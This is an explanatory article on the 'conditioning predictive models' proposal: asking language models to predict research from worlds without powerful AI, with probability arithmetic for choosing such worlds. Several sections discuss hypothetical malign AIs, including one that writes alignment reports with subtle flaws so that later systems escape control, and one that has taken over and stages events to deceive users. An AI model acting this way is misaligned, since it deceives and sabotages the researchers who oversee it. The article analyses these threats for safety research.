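# Asking language models to predict worlds without advanced AI

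## What a predictor is and why it might write as an AI

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a document and produces words that would plausibly come next. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, want to use such programs to get the results of future research sooner. A user would give the model the title page of a report that human experts might write after years of further work, and read the model's continuation as a prediction of what those experts would write.

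The plan's own supporters pointed out a weakness in it. If the most probable author of an outstanding report is a powerful AI, an accurate model will write what that AI would write, which might be intended to manipulate readers. The proposed remedy is to ask only about worlds without powerful AI, such as a past decade or an imagined present in which the technology stalled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the idea. Its example is a request to predict a report by human researchers on making AI systems safe. Hubinger and colleagues chose this request because they think it raises the difficulties that any equally hard request would.

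### From predicting text to predicting the world

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust a neural network, passage by passage over an enormous body of text, so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens the result to an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". To write, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token.

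A program that has to continue a news story about an election count will do better if it somehow represents the candidates, the state of the vote and the newspaper's habits. Hubinger and colleagues argue from cases like this that a capable language model must represent a good deal of the world, not just the mind of one author, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect the model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly, because the immediate surroundings have the most influence on the next word.

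A predictor is a model whose outputs are its best guess at what text or other data someone would observe, rather than steps toward a goal of its own. It would not try to turn the world into a giant computer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting the behaviour of something that would. That real language models are predictors in this sense is a hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including that a model is a loose bundle of rules of thumb or a deceptive agent that only pretends to predict. A reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), an earlier post by Jermyn, one of those colleagues, objected that the program AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds, so a language model may not need to simulate a world to predict a document. This is a reason to doubt that a tiny society runs inside the model, but it is a weaker objection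 to the proposal, which only needs the model's predictions to vary with the facts about the world in roughly the way that real documents do.

Every predictor learns about the world indirectly, through data. Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for the process by which the world becomes the model's training data, as the model itself represents that process. The word comes from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a program predicts the images from a security camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief replaces the diamond with a screen showing a picture of it, the camera's image stays the same, and so does the correct prediction. For a language model, the camera is a long chain in which people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, a crawler copies part of it, and filters discard part of the copy. A conversation that nobody wrote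 down can't enter the data this way, though it may have shaped a forum post that does.

### Prompts as evidence

The text that a user gives a model to continue is its prompt. On the predictor view a prompt is not an instruction. It is a piece of evidence: these words turned up in the data, so what kind of world and what kind of author probably produced them? The model's answer follows the ordinary rule for updating on evidence,

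P(world | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | world) × P(world),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each possible state of the world starts with some probability, and it gains or loses according to how readily it would have produced the words in the prompt. The continuation is then a draw from the documents that the surviving worlds would contain. Nothing requires the model to carry out this sum explicitly; the rule describes what an ideal predictor's outputs would look like.

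A condition is anything a user imposes on the model to make it predict a particular kind of world, and imposing one is called conditioning. The most familiar condition is a prompt, but further training on selected examples can also be one.

Conditioning a model on an event changes what it infers about the past as well as the future. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if someone will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inference also depends on the information the model already has, which makes it hard for the user to foresee. They imagine prompting a model with the news that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

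A model conditioned on a description returns likely ways of satisfying it rather than searching for the best one. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post from July 2022, illustrates this with paperclips, the stock example of a trivial goal that an AI pursues regardless of the harm. A predictor asked for a great many paperclips describes somebody going to a shop to buy them. Much of the method's appeal is that outputs stay close to the world described in the training data, as long as that world might plausibly contain what was requested.

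However, the user can condition only on observations, not on facts about the world. A prompt may contain the words "The New York Times" and a date, but so can a short story. Even if developers had labelled every training document with its web address, the label would still be an observation that could be forged or wrong. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. For example, it can specify that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there. An observation conditional can make a fact about the world likely, sometimes very likely, but can't guarantee it.

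The paper reports trying the running request on text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment being the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), the model produced an essay that opened by denying that any single solution exists. That was a sound prediction, because a document with that title written at that time would very probably not have contained a solution. When "ARC Technical Report" was put before the title, after the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, the model instead announced a full solution and outlined a plan for one. Adding a few words about the document's source therefore changed the kind of document the model predicted. This doesn't show that the plan was the best the model could produce, because the prompt called for a document that claims to solve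 the problem, and a document can claim that without containing a solution. The paper also notes that this model had received training beyond pretraining, which makes it harder to treat as a pure predictor.

Jermyn used an invented researcher, Alice, to illustrate the gap between what a prompt claims and who might have written it. His prompt introduces her as the world's best alignment researcher and then begins an interview. If her answers are good, the model might be predicting an able and helpful researcher, an overconfident human who happened to do well on the questions, or a hostile AI that is pretending to be helpful until it can take control. Adding proofs of 132 theorems to the prompt, as Alice's own work, makes the overconfident human much less likely, but it doesn't count against the hostile AI, which could also prove theorems. Evidence of competence helps rule out incompetent authors,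 but it doesn't show whether a competent author is honest or human.

### Which of today's systems are predictors

A base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, is the closest thing to a plain predictor, but few people use one. Developers turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude through further training that rewards some kinds of response and discourages others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that the later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, an assistant is still a kind of predictor, but one strongly conditioned to predict what the Assistant would write.

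In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thinks the evidence since 2023 has supported the claim that pretraining produces predictors rather than agents, even as models have grown much larger. He has lowered his estimate of the probability that pretraining alone causes a catastrophe from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. He thinks modest amounts of later training mostly draw out a character that the base model could already produce. He worries more about heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could turn a model into an agent with goals of its own. Such a model would no longer be a predictor, so conditioning it on a description of a world would not reliably control what it does.

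Anyone who types the running request into a commercial assistant gets an answer from a character who is an AI by design. Hubinger and colleagues single out this common setup, in which a predictor continues the AI's side of a conversation, as highly unsafe for very capable models, because nobody can be sure that the AI being predicted is trustworthy. Their proposal needs either a base model or a model further trained to predict human documents.

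### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues use the prompt "an exceptionally strong chess game" as an example. In 1990, the most likely source of such a game was a pair of very gifted human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a chess program. The same words had come to imply a different author because chess programs now played better than people.

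The same thing can happen to research reports, even if AIs write only a small share of them. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs write 10,000 of a million reports and humans write the other 990,000. If one AI report in ten reaches some very high standard, and one human report in ten thousand does, there are 1,000 outstanding reports by AIs and 99 by humans. A predictor whose only evidence is that the report is outstanding should then favour an AI author by about ten to one, although AIs wrote only 1 per cent of all reports. If AIs write a tenth of all reports, the odds pass a hundred to one. If the user instead asks for a standard that both kinds of author reach equally often, the quality of the text is no evidence of who wrote it, and the probability of an AI author stays at the original 1 per cent.

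A predictor might write as an AI for two reasons. AI-written text makes up a growing part of what models train on, which raises the starting probability that any document was written by an AI. And as AI systems improve, excellence itself becomes a sign of their work. The second reason is the bigger problem for the running request, because the user wants the report for its excellence.

Hubinger and colleagues thought they could already see the effect in text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model. Under the heading "The future of AI", at zero temperature, it wrote a bland article about lost jobs and possible misuse, then credited it to "an AI writer". They took this to mean that, by the end of the article, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI having written it.

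Their footnotes weaken the example considerably. This model had also been trained further after pretraining, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead of the bottom, the model gave the name "Sophia". A high starting probability of AI authorship would not explain that difference. The article may instead have read like machine text, or a line about authorship so late in an article may mostly accompany machine text. They could repeat the result on the same day but not later, when the same prompt gave different output. A zero-temperature sample also shows only which continuation ranked first, and that continuation can have a probability well under one half. The sample therefore illustrates the mechanism without measuring its strength, and the case for taking the danger seriously rests on the reasoning about authorship.

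### Why a weak model can still do harm

An AI author may be harmless, but it becomes a problem if the model's best explanation for the text is an AI that is trying to get something from its readers. Hubinger and colleagues describe such an AI's task as easy, since it could publish alignment research that would mislead people if a model showed it to them. In the running example, this might be a report that recommends a training method with a subtle flaw that leaves later AI systems under nobody's control. The model can predict such an AI without having encountered one in its training data. It only has to assign the possibility some probability, as any informed person would, and a request for work beyond what humans are likely to produce then raises that probability. This is why Hubinger and colleagues expect models to predict malign superintelligent AIs before any actually exist.

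A model of modest ability could still do a lot of damage this way. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher who sincerely tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. This researcher is no more intelligent than any colleague, yet relying on their reports would be foolish, and an institute with hundreds of such people could be a danger to everyone. Limited ability makes the sabotage cruder, but the text is still an attempt at sabotage. A reader who takes it for a sincere attempt to help will look for honest mistakes and miss deliberate errors.

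The size of the risk does depend on the model's ability, though. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that even "a really dumb model" can try to output what a superintelligent AI would, and will be very bad at it. He expects both the imitation and the concealment to improve as the predictor does. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, from September 2022, called the risk of a manipulative simulation very low at the time and recommended accepting some of it to reduce other risks, such as running out of time. That was a reasonable view of the models of 2022, but it does little to show that the risk is low for a model good enough to write the report the user wants.

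### Why the ordinary future is safe only if it was going to be safe anyway

The most obvious version of the running example asks the model to predict what alignment researchers will actually have published by 2050. This request seems modest because human researchers would have written these reports anyway. Reading them early should be no worse than waiting for them, and a text written only by humans is probably about as trustworthy as the people who wrote it.

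The model has to predict which future arrives, and a good predictor spreads its probability over the possible futures according to how likely they are. In some of them a misaligned AI has taken control by 2050, and anything published under human researchers' names is either the AI's own work or something it allowed. The chance of drawing a report from one of those futures is at least roughly the probability the model assigns to such a takeover by that date. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where misaligned AI was unlikely to appear anyway. Used like this, it would not reduce the overall risk.

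Bits give a rough measure of how much selection the user has to supply, with each bit halving the set of possibilities. If the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity avoiding a takeover, then 31 of every 32 futures it might sample are bad, and the user has to supply five bits of selection to reliably get the good one. At a chance of one in a million, the user has to supply about twenty bits. The ordinary ways of avoiding a takeover are then so improbable that most of the futures that avoid it may be bizarre, with an asteroid strike or a nuclear war instead of a long period of quiet research. Simply adding "and no AI takes over" to the request would tend to return one of these bizarre futures.

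The argument is strong against distant dates, which leave more time for a hostile AI to appear, and weaker against near ones. A model might give a takeover a 50 per cent chance by 2050 but only a 1 per cent chance within the next year (these figures are also invented), and getting a year of research in advance would be useful. But the user can safely ask only for an ordinary year of research. If the user also demands that the year end with a complete solution to alignment, human success on that schedule is so improbable that a deceptive AI becomes a serious alternative explanation for the document. How much a user can safely ask for depends on the probability that the model gave, before reading the request, to a hidden AI already at work in a world that looks free of AI.

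### How the proposal developed

By 2020, people discussing AI safety online were asking what could go wrong if "GPT-N", an imagined successor to GPT-3, wrote a post for the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish and debate. Some feared it would argue very persuasively for false conclusions, and others feared it would start to work out what an unfriendly AI would do. The idea took its present form in 2022. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* credits the strategy to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who described language models as simulators. Jermyn, responding to a question from Hubinger, added the step that matters most here, which is to describe a different world and let its people do the research. In his version, humanity bans machine-learning research in the year 2000, and the user asks for the alignment textbook that its researchers finish in the year 4000.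 A reader replied that the most likely history behind such a strange world might be that an AI had already taken over and was staging it to get itself simulated. In the 2023 paper, Hubinger, Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton brought the proposal and this objection together. They concluded that the most promising use of a predictor is to predict humans doing complex tasks in the absence of AIs, and they considered a range of worlds where humans might do this, from the very near future to the past.

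## Choosing a world without powerful AI

The user can ask about a past, near-future or counterfactual world with no powerful AI that could write or shape the predicted text. Such a world might lack it because the year is too early, because nobody has had time to build it yet, because the chips aren't available, or because people have banned it.

The user would describe this world to the model through documents. In the setup that *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes, a user who wants a world where countries cooperate on AI safety writes the press statements, news articles and research papers that would be on the internet in such a world. The user then adds the title of a new paper, such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and the model writes the paper.

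An unlikely condition makes a hidden AI more probable, and a long predicted history gives people in it time to build a new one. The same post suggests that ten years of history might be fine, but that over a thousand years the predicted world would probably build a misaligned AI. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, because the events that would delay AI the longest are mostly the least likely.

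Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the user should exclude every powerful AI from the predicted world, not only hostile ones, because other predictors there could make a prediction self-fulfilling.

### The very near future

The mildest condition changes only the date. The user asks for a report from a year or two after the training data end, which leaves little time for anyone to build a powerful AI. In July 2022, Jermyn proposed asking for the contents of the Alignment Forum five years ahead, or less if five years seemed risky. The right period depends on how soon the model predicts powerful AI will arrive, so one that was reasonable in 2022 may be much too long for a later model.

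Jermyn suggested two ways to get somewhat more than a preview. The user can specify that researchers spend more of their time on the problems the user considers most important, which is a small enough change that the model would be unlikely to attribute it to an AI. The user can also ask for a post, written at the end of the period, in which a leading researcher says what the field should have worked on instead. Such a post could save people years of exploring a dead end.

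A prediction limited to the near future covers little research time. Hubinger and colleagues reject one way around this, which is to put the first predicted report into a new prompt, as if it existed today, and ask for the years that follow. A year's worth of research is far less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and a powerful AI would be an obvious explanation for its sudden appearance.

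They suggest splitting the problem into parts and running many short predictions in parallel, each from its own prompt. This only helps with problems that people can divide up, and each run adds another chance that the model will predict a text written by a hostile AI. If that chance is 1 per cent per run and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 runs goes wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. But the runs may not be independent. The user may be unsure whether a hostile AI will exist next year while the model has a firm answer. In that case either all the runs are safe or all of them are dangerous, so doing more runs doesn't increase the risk.

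### A future with fewer chips

A user who needs more years can ask about a future in which something slows AI down. Jermyn's mildest example is a United States ban on exporting AI chip designs. American companies design most of these chips and factories abroad make them, so a ban would set production back by a few years while new factories were built in the United States. He thought it would be fairly easy to get a model to treat such a ban as real, given the country's history of protectionist policy. Hubinger and colleagues add a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in supply chains, a sharp rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare, and an "AI winter", a period in which the field loses funding and interest.

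*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* advises conditioning on the broadest event that would prevent powerful AI, because every unnecessary detail makes the condition less likely. "A long worldwide shortage of AI chips" covers the ban, the disaster and the broken supply chains, so it is at least as probable as any one of them. The user doesn't have to choose a cause, because the model can fill it in.

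The most extreme version is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to work for a long time without anyone building a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that nuclear war is not that unlikely. But the survivors might not write the report. They would have few computers for experiments, and people rebuilding farms and power stations would have little reason to fund safety research on machines nobody can make. Milder shortages have the same drawback to a lesser degree, since whatever slows AI down also removes some of the equipment and motive for studying its safety.

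A shortage that begins after the training data ends can't rule out an AI that already exists. No condition on the future can push the risk below the probability the model already assigned to such an AI, called the baseline probability. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this baseline could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor good enough to use, if only because the model will be uncertain about what is going on inside AI companies.

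### The present with something changed

The user can instead ask about a counterfactual present in which the report already exists, which leaves no future years for somebody to build a powerful AI. Language models may write about the present even if the user doesn't ask them to. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2023 that the models mostly weren't predicting the future. They found that GPT-3.5 tended to write like somebody living now, even when they explicitly told it not to.

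A report from the present can only contain what people could plausibly have written by now, which is enough for a good survey or a modest new result. If the user asks for more, the most likely explanation for the document may be that it is a joke. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a great title for an April Fools' Day post. The user can add observations that a joke wouldn't explain, such as the same page on several days, detailed technical reviews from other sources, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers that the solution works. These should rule out a joke by humans, but an AI that had taken control could arrange all of them.

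The model might infer a milder explanation, that AI safety research is further along in this world. Hubinger and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, in a footnote. It would make the counterfactual present much safer by limiting how strange the predicted world has to be. A user who wanted to rely on it could specify in the prompt that the field started earlier, but would then be asking about a different past.

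### Two ways of predicting the past

Moving the whole prediction into the past lowers the baseline probability of a hidden AI, because that probability then depends on how likely one would have seemed at the time. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

Developers can train the model only on text from before a cutoff, such as the end of 2019, and the user can then ask about the years between the cutoff and the present. The training data contain no record of those years, so an invented event in them doesn't contradict the data. Alternatively, developers can train the model on everything, and the user can ask for a counterfactual past, which differs from the past in the training data. If a model has data up to 2022 and the user asks about a nuclear war in 2020, the data contain overwhelming evidence that no such war took place.

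Training on old data gives the user more assurance about what the model is predicting, but it makes the model much less capable. The developers have to leave out all recent text, and the user can ask about only a short stretch of history unless the cutoff is very early. Vintage models, which learn only from text written before a historical cutoff, are the extreme case. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, mentions one trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

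Some evidence suggests that predicting forward from old data can work. Wilkens cites a study in which Kozlowski and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 about COVID-19 policies. The model's training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic, yet it reproduced the observed differences between supporters of different parties in 84 per cent of cases. Party attitudes already visible in 2019 may explain much of this result. Predicting which side of a dispute people will take is also much easier than predicting their research.

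*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests that old data also lets the user take advantage of hindsight. Suppose that researchers realise in 2035 that a plan they overlooked in 2030 would have worked. They could take a model with data up to 2030, condition on their younger selves having chosen that plan, and read the results. The condition would be most probable if they had missed the plan by accident. It would still be unlikely if almost nobody in 2030 could have thought of the plan.

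The second method keeps all the data and puts no limit on how early the predicted history can diverge from the real one. If models could do this well, the method would allow very long stretches of research in worlds where AI never got started, which is why Hubinger and colleagues call it very promising.

### Patient Research

*Conditioning Generative Models* describes the most ambitious counterfactual past, a world without machine learning. Jermyn calls this approach "Patient Research". After the ban in 2000, governments treat any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, which would have covered nearly every computer processor on sale at the time. They supervise optimisation software as strictly as aeroplane software, and computers run only programs that carry an official signature. Humanity also spends 2 per cent of its economic output on the alignment problem.

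These arrangements last for 2,000 years. People sometimes break the ban, but none of their systems reaches human level in any area covered by a list of tests. The textbook of the year 4000 contains proofs that its methods work. Over the next century, other people build machines to check the proofs, and researchers who did not work on the book confirm that it is correct.

Almost every clause makes an unwanted explanation less likely. The chip limit makes a secret AI harder to build. The spending shows that people have the money and motive that survivors of a nuclear war would lack. The century of checking makes it less likely that the authors were merely confused, and 2,000 years gives humans a long time to solve the problem, if they can.

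Jermyn also proposed generating several textbooks from slightly different versions of the world, comparing them, and running the proofs through a checker built in the real world. The comparison should expose honest mistakes, which would probably vary from book to book. It is a poor defence against hidden AIs, though, because they might all have reason to plant the same error. Checking the proofs would also have limited use. Hubinger and colleagues think people know how to formally verify hardly any of the outputs they want from a powerful AI.

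The world's long history makes it useful but also improbable. If, for example, the ban had a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each year, it would have a 13.5 per cent chance of surviving all 2,000 years. At 99 per cent a year, the chance would fall to about two in a billion. No international agreement has lasted anywhere near that long, so a model has little evidence for choosing between these figures.

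When a reader suspected a hidden AI behind this history, Jermyn replied that the model's expectations come from its training data, and asked why those data should favour a scheming AI over humans who happened to do something odd. His own reservation was that the model might not be able to handle arbitrary conditions or predict over such long periods. Either limitation, he thought, would make most of the exciting uses much less plausible.

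### Aeroplanes without industry

In July 2022 Jermyn described how a model might fail in this way. If a user describes a past in which the industrial revolution shouldn't have happened, the model might still produce a history in which industry develops some other way and aeroplanes appear, because its training data are full of them. This would be worse than inaccuracy alone, because a model that keeps steering its histories toward the real one is sampling from a narrow and improbable set of worlds, and the user can't foresee what those worlds contain. In Patient Research, the same fault could produce a world that bans machine learning in 2000 but still has chatbots by the 2020s, one of which could write the textbook.

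Experiments on more recent models suggest that he was right to worry. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise followed by a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. For example, they told the model that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The models answered 90 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly when the premise agreed with what they had learned in training, but accuracy fell to nearly 50 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve, when the premise contradicted it. Further training on 160 such examples barely helped GPT-4o.

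Yamin and colleagues suspect that the later training of commercial assistants causes part of the problem because it rewards factual answers. A base model might therefore do better. To remove this influence, they also trained small models from scratch on invented facts. Across their experiments, further training had limited success in teaching the skill and often damaged the facts the models had stored.

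In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to writing history, asking six newer models 220 open-ended questions about how the world would differ if some condition changed. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, scoring GPT-5.5 highest at 64.62 out of 100 and GLM-5.1 lowest at 51.99. One persistent fault was "premise drift", in which an answer departs from the world the question describes, but the scores don't measure how often this happened. Half of each score depends on whether the answer clearly states the causal links it relies on, and the other half on a checklist of points to cover. A model could therefore stick to the premise throughout and still lose marks for leaving out a causal link.

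Both experiments asked a model to reason about a premise roughly one sentence long, whereas the proposal asks a predictor to continue documents from another world. Fifty convincing newspaper articles might hold a model to a counterfactual past better than one sentence would, but the evidence from literary research isn't encouraging. Wilkens reports that when Underwood and colleagues prompted a modern model with prose from an earlier period, its output didn't fit that period. Further training on period text produced results that fooled simple automated judges but not human experts.

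Even a model that could keep to the premise might misread the request. Hubinger and colleagues note that it could treat a counterfactual past as fiction, or as evidence that deceptive AIs had interfered with history.

### Redirecting Civilization

Jermyn responded by no longer asking for counterfactual pasts. In a second plan, "Redirecting Civilization", every condition is set after the training data ends, so no recorded event can contradict it. The goal is still thousands of years of human research, but the plan reaches it in steps.

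The user begins by delaying AI with something mild, such as the ban on exporting chip designs. This gives the user time to steer civilisation away from wanting powerful AI. Jermyn's example is a new religion that teaches that only the products of human work have dignity. If it became prominent enough, people might put their efforts into something like exploring space in person instead of AI research. The long period of alignment research starts only after this cultural change.

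The delay has to come before the religion because a large, coordinated change in human values would be evidence that an AI was manipulating the public. If the user asks for the religion while powerful AI is still plausible, the model may predict a world that such an AI controls. Once a chip shortage has made such an AI very unlikely in the years concerned, the religion probably has human causes. The chip ban can safely come first because governments do things like that without help from an AI. This order protects against an AI built during the predicted history, but less against one that already exists, which could have arranged the chip ban too.

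Jermyn suggested moving gradually, perhaps a month at a time, and using the model to search for a likely and entirely human path away from AI. Even if each step is likely, the whole path can be very unlikely. If each of sixty monthly conditions has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.2 per cent.

A reader doubted that anyone would have a model able to predict a thousand years of history before somebody built a dangerous AI. Jermyn wasn't sure either. He hoped that a capable model could take shortcuts, so that predicting twice as much history would take less than twice as much computing.

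### A trusted method as a backstop

Even a carefully chosen world may still contain some AI. As a backstop, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the prompt also establish that, if anyone in this world did build a powerful AI, the accepted method would be one the user considers relatively safe. One candidate is whole brain emulation, which reproduces the workings of a human brain on a computer. Another is imitative amplification, in which developers train a model to imitate a person who has copies of the model to help.

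Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI wrote the report, and a 20 per cent chance that such an AI would be trustworthy. The chance of an untrustworthy AI author is then 8 per cent. If the backstop raises the chance of trustworthiness to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 4 per cent. In practice, adding the backstop also makes the whole condition a little less likely, which cancels some of the benefit. The backstop does not protect against a hidden AI that somebody had already built by another method, and even a trustworthy AI could make predictions self-fulfilling.

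Hubinger and colleagues also considered asking about worlds with trustworthy AIs as the main strategy. The obvious objection is that anyone who knew how to build a trustworthy AI could just build one. They answer that the predicted world could have better coordination, or more thorough testing, than the real one. But the user would still need a very good idea of which method to name, and the researchers didn't think anybody had one.

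### Which world suits the request

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the arguments above.

| World | Plausibility | Time for research | Dependence on untested generalisation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very near future | High for ordinary progress | A year or two per run | Low to moderate: the model must predict beyond its data | Modest, but more with many parallel runs |
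| Future with fewer chips | Fair for a shortage, lower for a nuclear war | Several years, or decades after a war | Moderate | Good if researchers keep their funding and some computers |
| Counterfactual present | High for ordinary work, very low for a full solution | None beyond the present | Moderate: the model may read the prompt as fiction | Low |
| Past, from old data only | High for ordinary progress | From the cutoff to the present | Low to moderate | Limited by a weaker model with older knowledge |
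| Patient Research | Very low | 2,000 years | Very high | Enormous if it worked |
| Redirecting Civilization | Very low | Thousands of years | High | Enormous if it worked |

The best starting point for a report on making AI systems safe is the near future with a mild chip shortage. The user could write a few news stories about the shortage, add a statement from leading researchers in favour of a trusted method, and finish with the title page of a report dated two years after the training data end. The title should name one part of the problem, such as how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, because a complete solution in two years is too unlikely. Other prompts could cover other parts, and one could ask for the researchers' regrets. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that the user can get only text from the predicted world, so the method suits a written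 report but could not deliver a treaty or a well-trained generation of researchers.

If the model's baseline probability of a hidden AI is already too high for this, the natural alternative is to use old training data, but choosing the cutoff is difficult. Data ending in 1930 would contain nothing about modern computers or the problem of controlling an AI. Data ending in the late 2010s would include AI safety research that the model could continue, and a hidden AI was much less plausible then. However, the researchers it predicts would know nothing about systems built since, so the user would have to ask for general methods and work out how to apply them to current models.

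## How unlikely a condition can be before the model suspects a hidden AI

When a prompt sets an unlikely condition, the model can attribute it to people or to a hidden AI. The probability it assigns to each explanation depends on the baseline probability of a hidden AI (m), the chance that the condition would arise without one (c), and the chance that a hidden AI would produce it (s).

Suppose that m and c are both 1 per cent, and that a hidden AI would be certain to produce the condition, so s is 1. Of 10,000 possible worlds, 100 contain a hidden AI and 9,900 don't. All 100 worlds with a hidden AI meet the condition, along with 99 of the others. A report drawn from these 199 worlds has about a 50 per cent chance of coming from a world that only people have shaped. In general,

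P(human-made world | condition) = (1 − m)c / ((1 − m)c + ms).

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* sets s to 1 by assuming that a hidden AI wants to influence the people who ask a model about its world, can work out what they will ask for, and can arrange events to match. This assumption is close to a worst case, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hidden AI start at m/(1 − m), and the condition multiplies them by s/c. If s is 1 and people would bring about the condition one time in a hundred, the odds increase a hundredfold. c has to include every way the condition could arise without a hidden AI, including causes the user hasn't thought of.

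Even a condition that was certain to arise anyway leaves the chance of a hidden AI at the baseline, m, because it rules out no worlds with or without one. No condition can push the risk below m, because it would have to be more likely in a world without a hidden AI than in a world with one, which is impossible if the AI can stage anything. There is also a lower limit on c. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once a condition is less likely than the baseline, the user should expect the output to come from the hidden AI.

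### What an earlier baseline buys

The formula shows how much a user gains from the lower baseline that comes with older data. The table gives the chance that the predicted world is human-made for two example baselines, with s set to 1.

| Chance of the condition without a hidden AI (c) | Human-made, if m = 0.01% | Human-made, if m = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 49.7% |
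| 0.1% | 90.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

Lowering the baseline probability of a hidden AI from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent lets the user impose a condition about a hundred times less likely at the same risk, or about 6.6 more bits of selection. To keep the risk at 1 per cent, the condition has to be roughly a hundred times as likely as a hidden AI. The condition's probability, c, can therefore be as low as about 1 per cent when the baseline is 0.01 per cent. If the baseline is 1 per cent, the risk is already at the limit before any condition is imposed, so the user can't safely impose an unlikely one.

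Ordinary requests use up this allowance quickly. In the near-future version of the running example, the user requests a safety report written two years from now during a chip shortage. Suppose the model assigns the shortage a probability of 20 per cent. Given the shortage, it assigns 25 per cent to a public statement in favour of a trusted method, and given both, 20 per cent to a report on the chosen topic. The whole condition then has a probability, c, of 1 per cent, and with the lower baseline the report is 99 per cent likely to come from a human-made world. If the user also asks for a quality that only one in a hundred such reports would reach, c falls to 0.01 per cent and the likelihood of a human-made world falls to 50 per cent.

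These figures cover only an AI that already exists when the predicted history starts. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody builds one during the two years and that it writes the report, the 99 per cent falls to about 98 per cent.

### How much risk is worth taking

The right limit depends on what else the user could do. Suppose some other plan has a chance q of success. Asking the model can't be the better choice unless the chance of a human-made report is greater than q. Rearranging the formula, with s at 1, gives

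c > m/(1 − m) × q/(1 − q).

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* tells users never to impose a condition less likely than the product of those two odds. With a baseline of 1 per cent, a user whose alternative has a 20 per cent chance of success should reject any condition less likely than about 0.25 per cent. If the alternative has an 80 per cent chance, the limit rises to about 4 per cent. Users whose alternative is likely to fail can therefore justify less likely conditions than users whose alternative is likely to succeed.

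The post warns users to stay well above this limit. At the limit, the gamble breaks even only if every human-made report guarantees success, and going near it would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts. The post also counts stopping and letting events take their course as an alternative plan. If earlier predictions have helped, stopping becomes more attractive and the limit rises, so the user should eventually stop asking.

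The post illustrates the tradeoff between speed and risk with a project expected to solve alignment in 35 years, when powerful AI is expected in 25. Both forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the project has about an 8 per cent chance of finishing first. Saving ten years of work would raise that to 50 per cent, and saving twenty would raise it to 92 per cent.

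A user should accept a large risk for the first ten years. They raise the chance of success from 8 to 50 per cent, which is worthwhile even if the chance of reading a hidden AI's report is as high as 84 per cent, because most of the futures such a report would ruin were going to fail anyway. The next ten years raise the chance of success from 50 to 92 per cent, and the break-even risk falls to about 46 per cent. A third decade would raise it only to 99.8 per cent, so it would justify a risk of less than 8 per cent.

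### Predicting a plan or carrying it out

Someone with a plan to solve alignment could ask the model to predict a world where the plan succeeds, divide the plan among several predictions, or carry it out in the real world. According to the post, the best choice depends on how likely the plan is to work and on the model's baseline.

For a single prediction, the formula above gives the chance of a safe result, with c as the plan's chance of success. For a plan in parts, the user applies the formula to each part and multiplies the results. For a plan carried out in reality, the chance of a safe result is c. No baseline is needed because the post assumes that the real world contains no hidden AI, since if it does, the user has already lost.

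The table applies this to plans with two equal halves, treating the halves and the risks of the two runs as independent.

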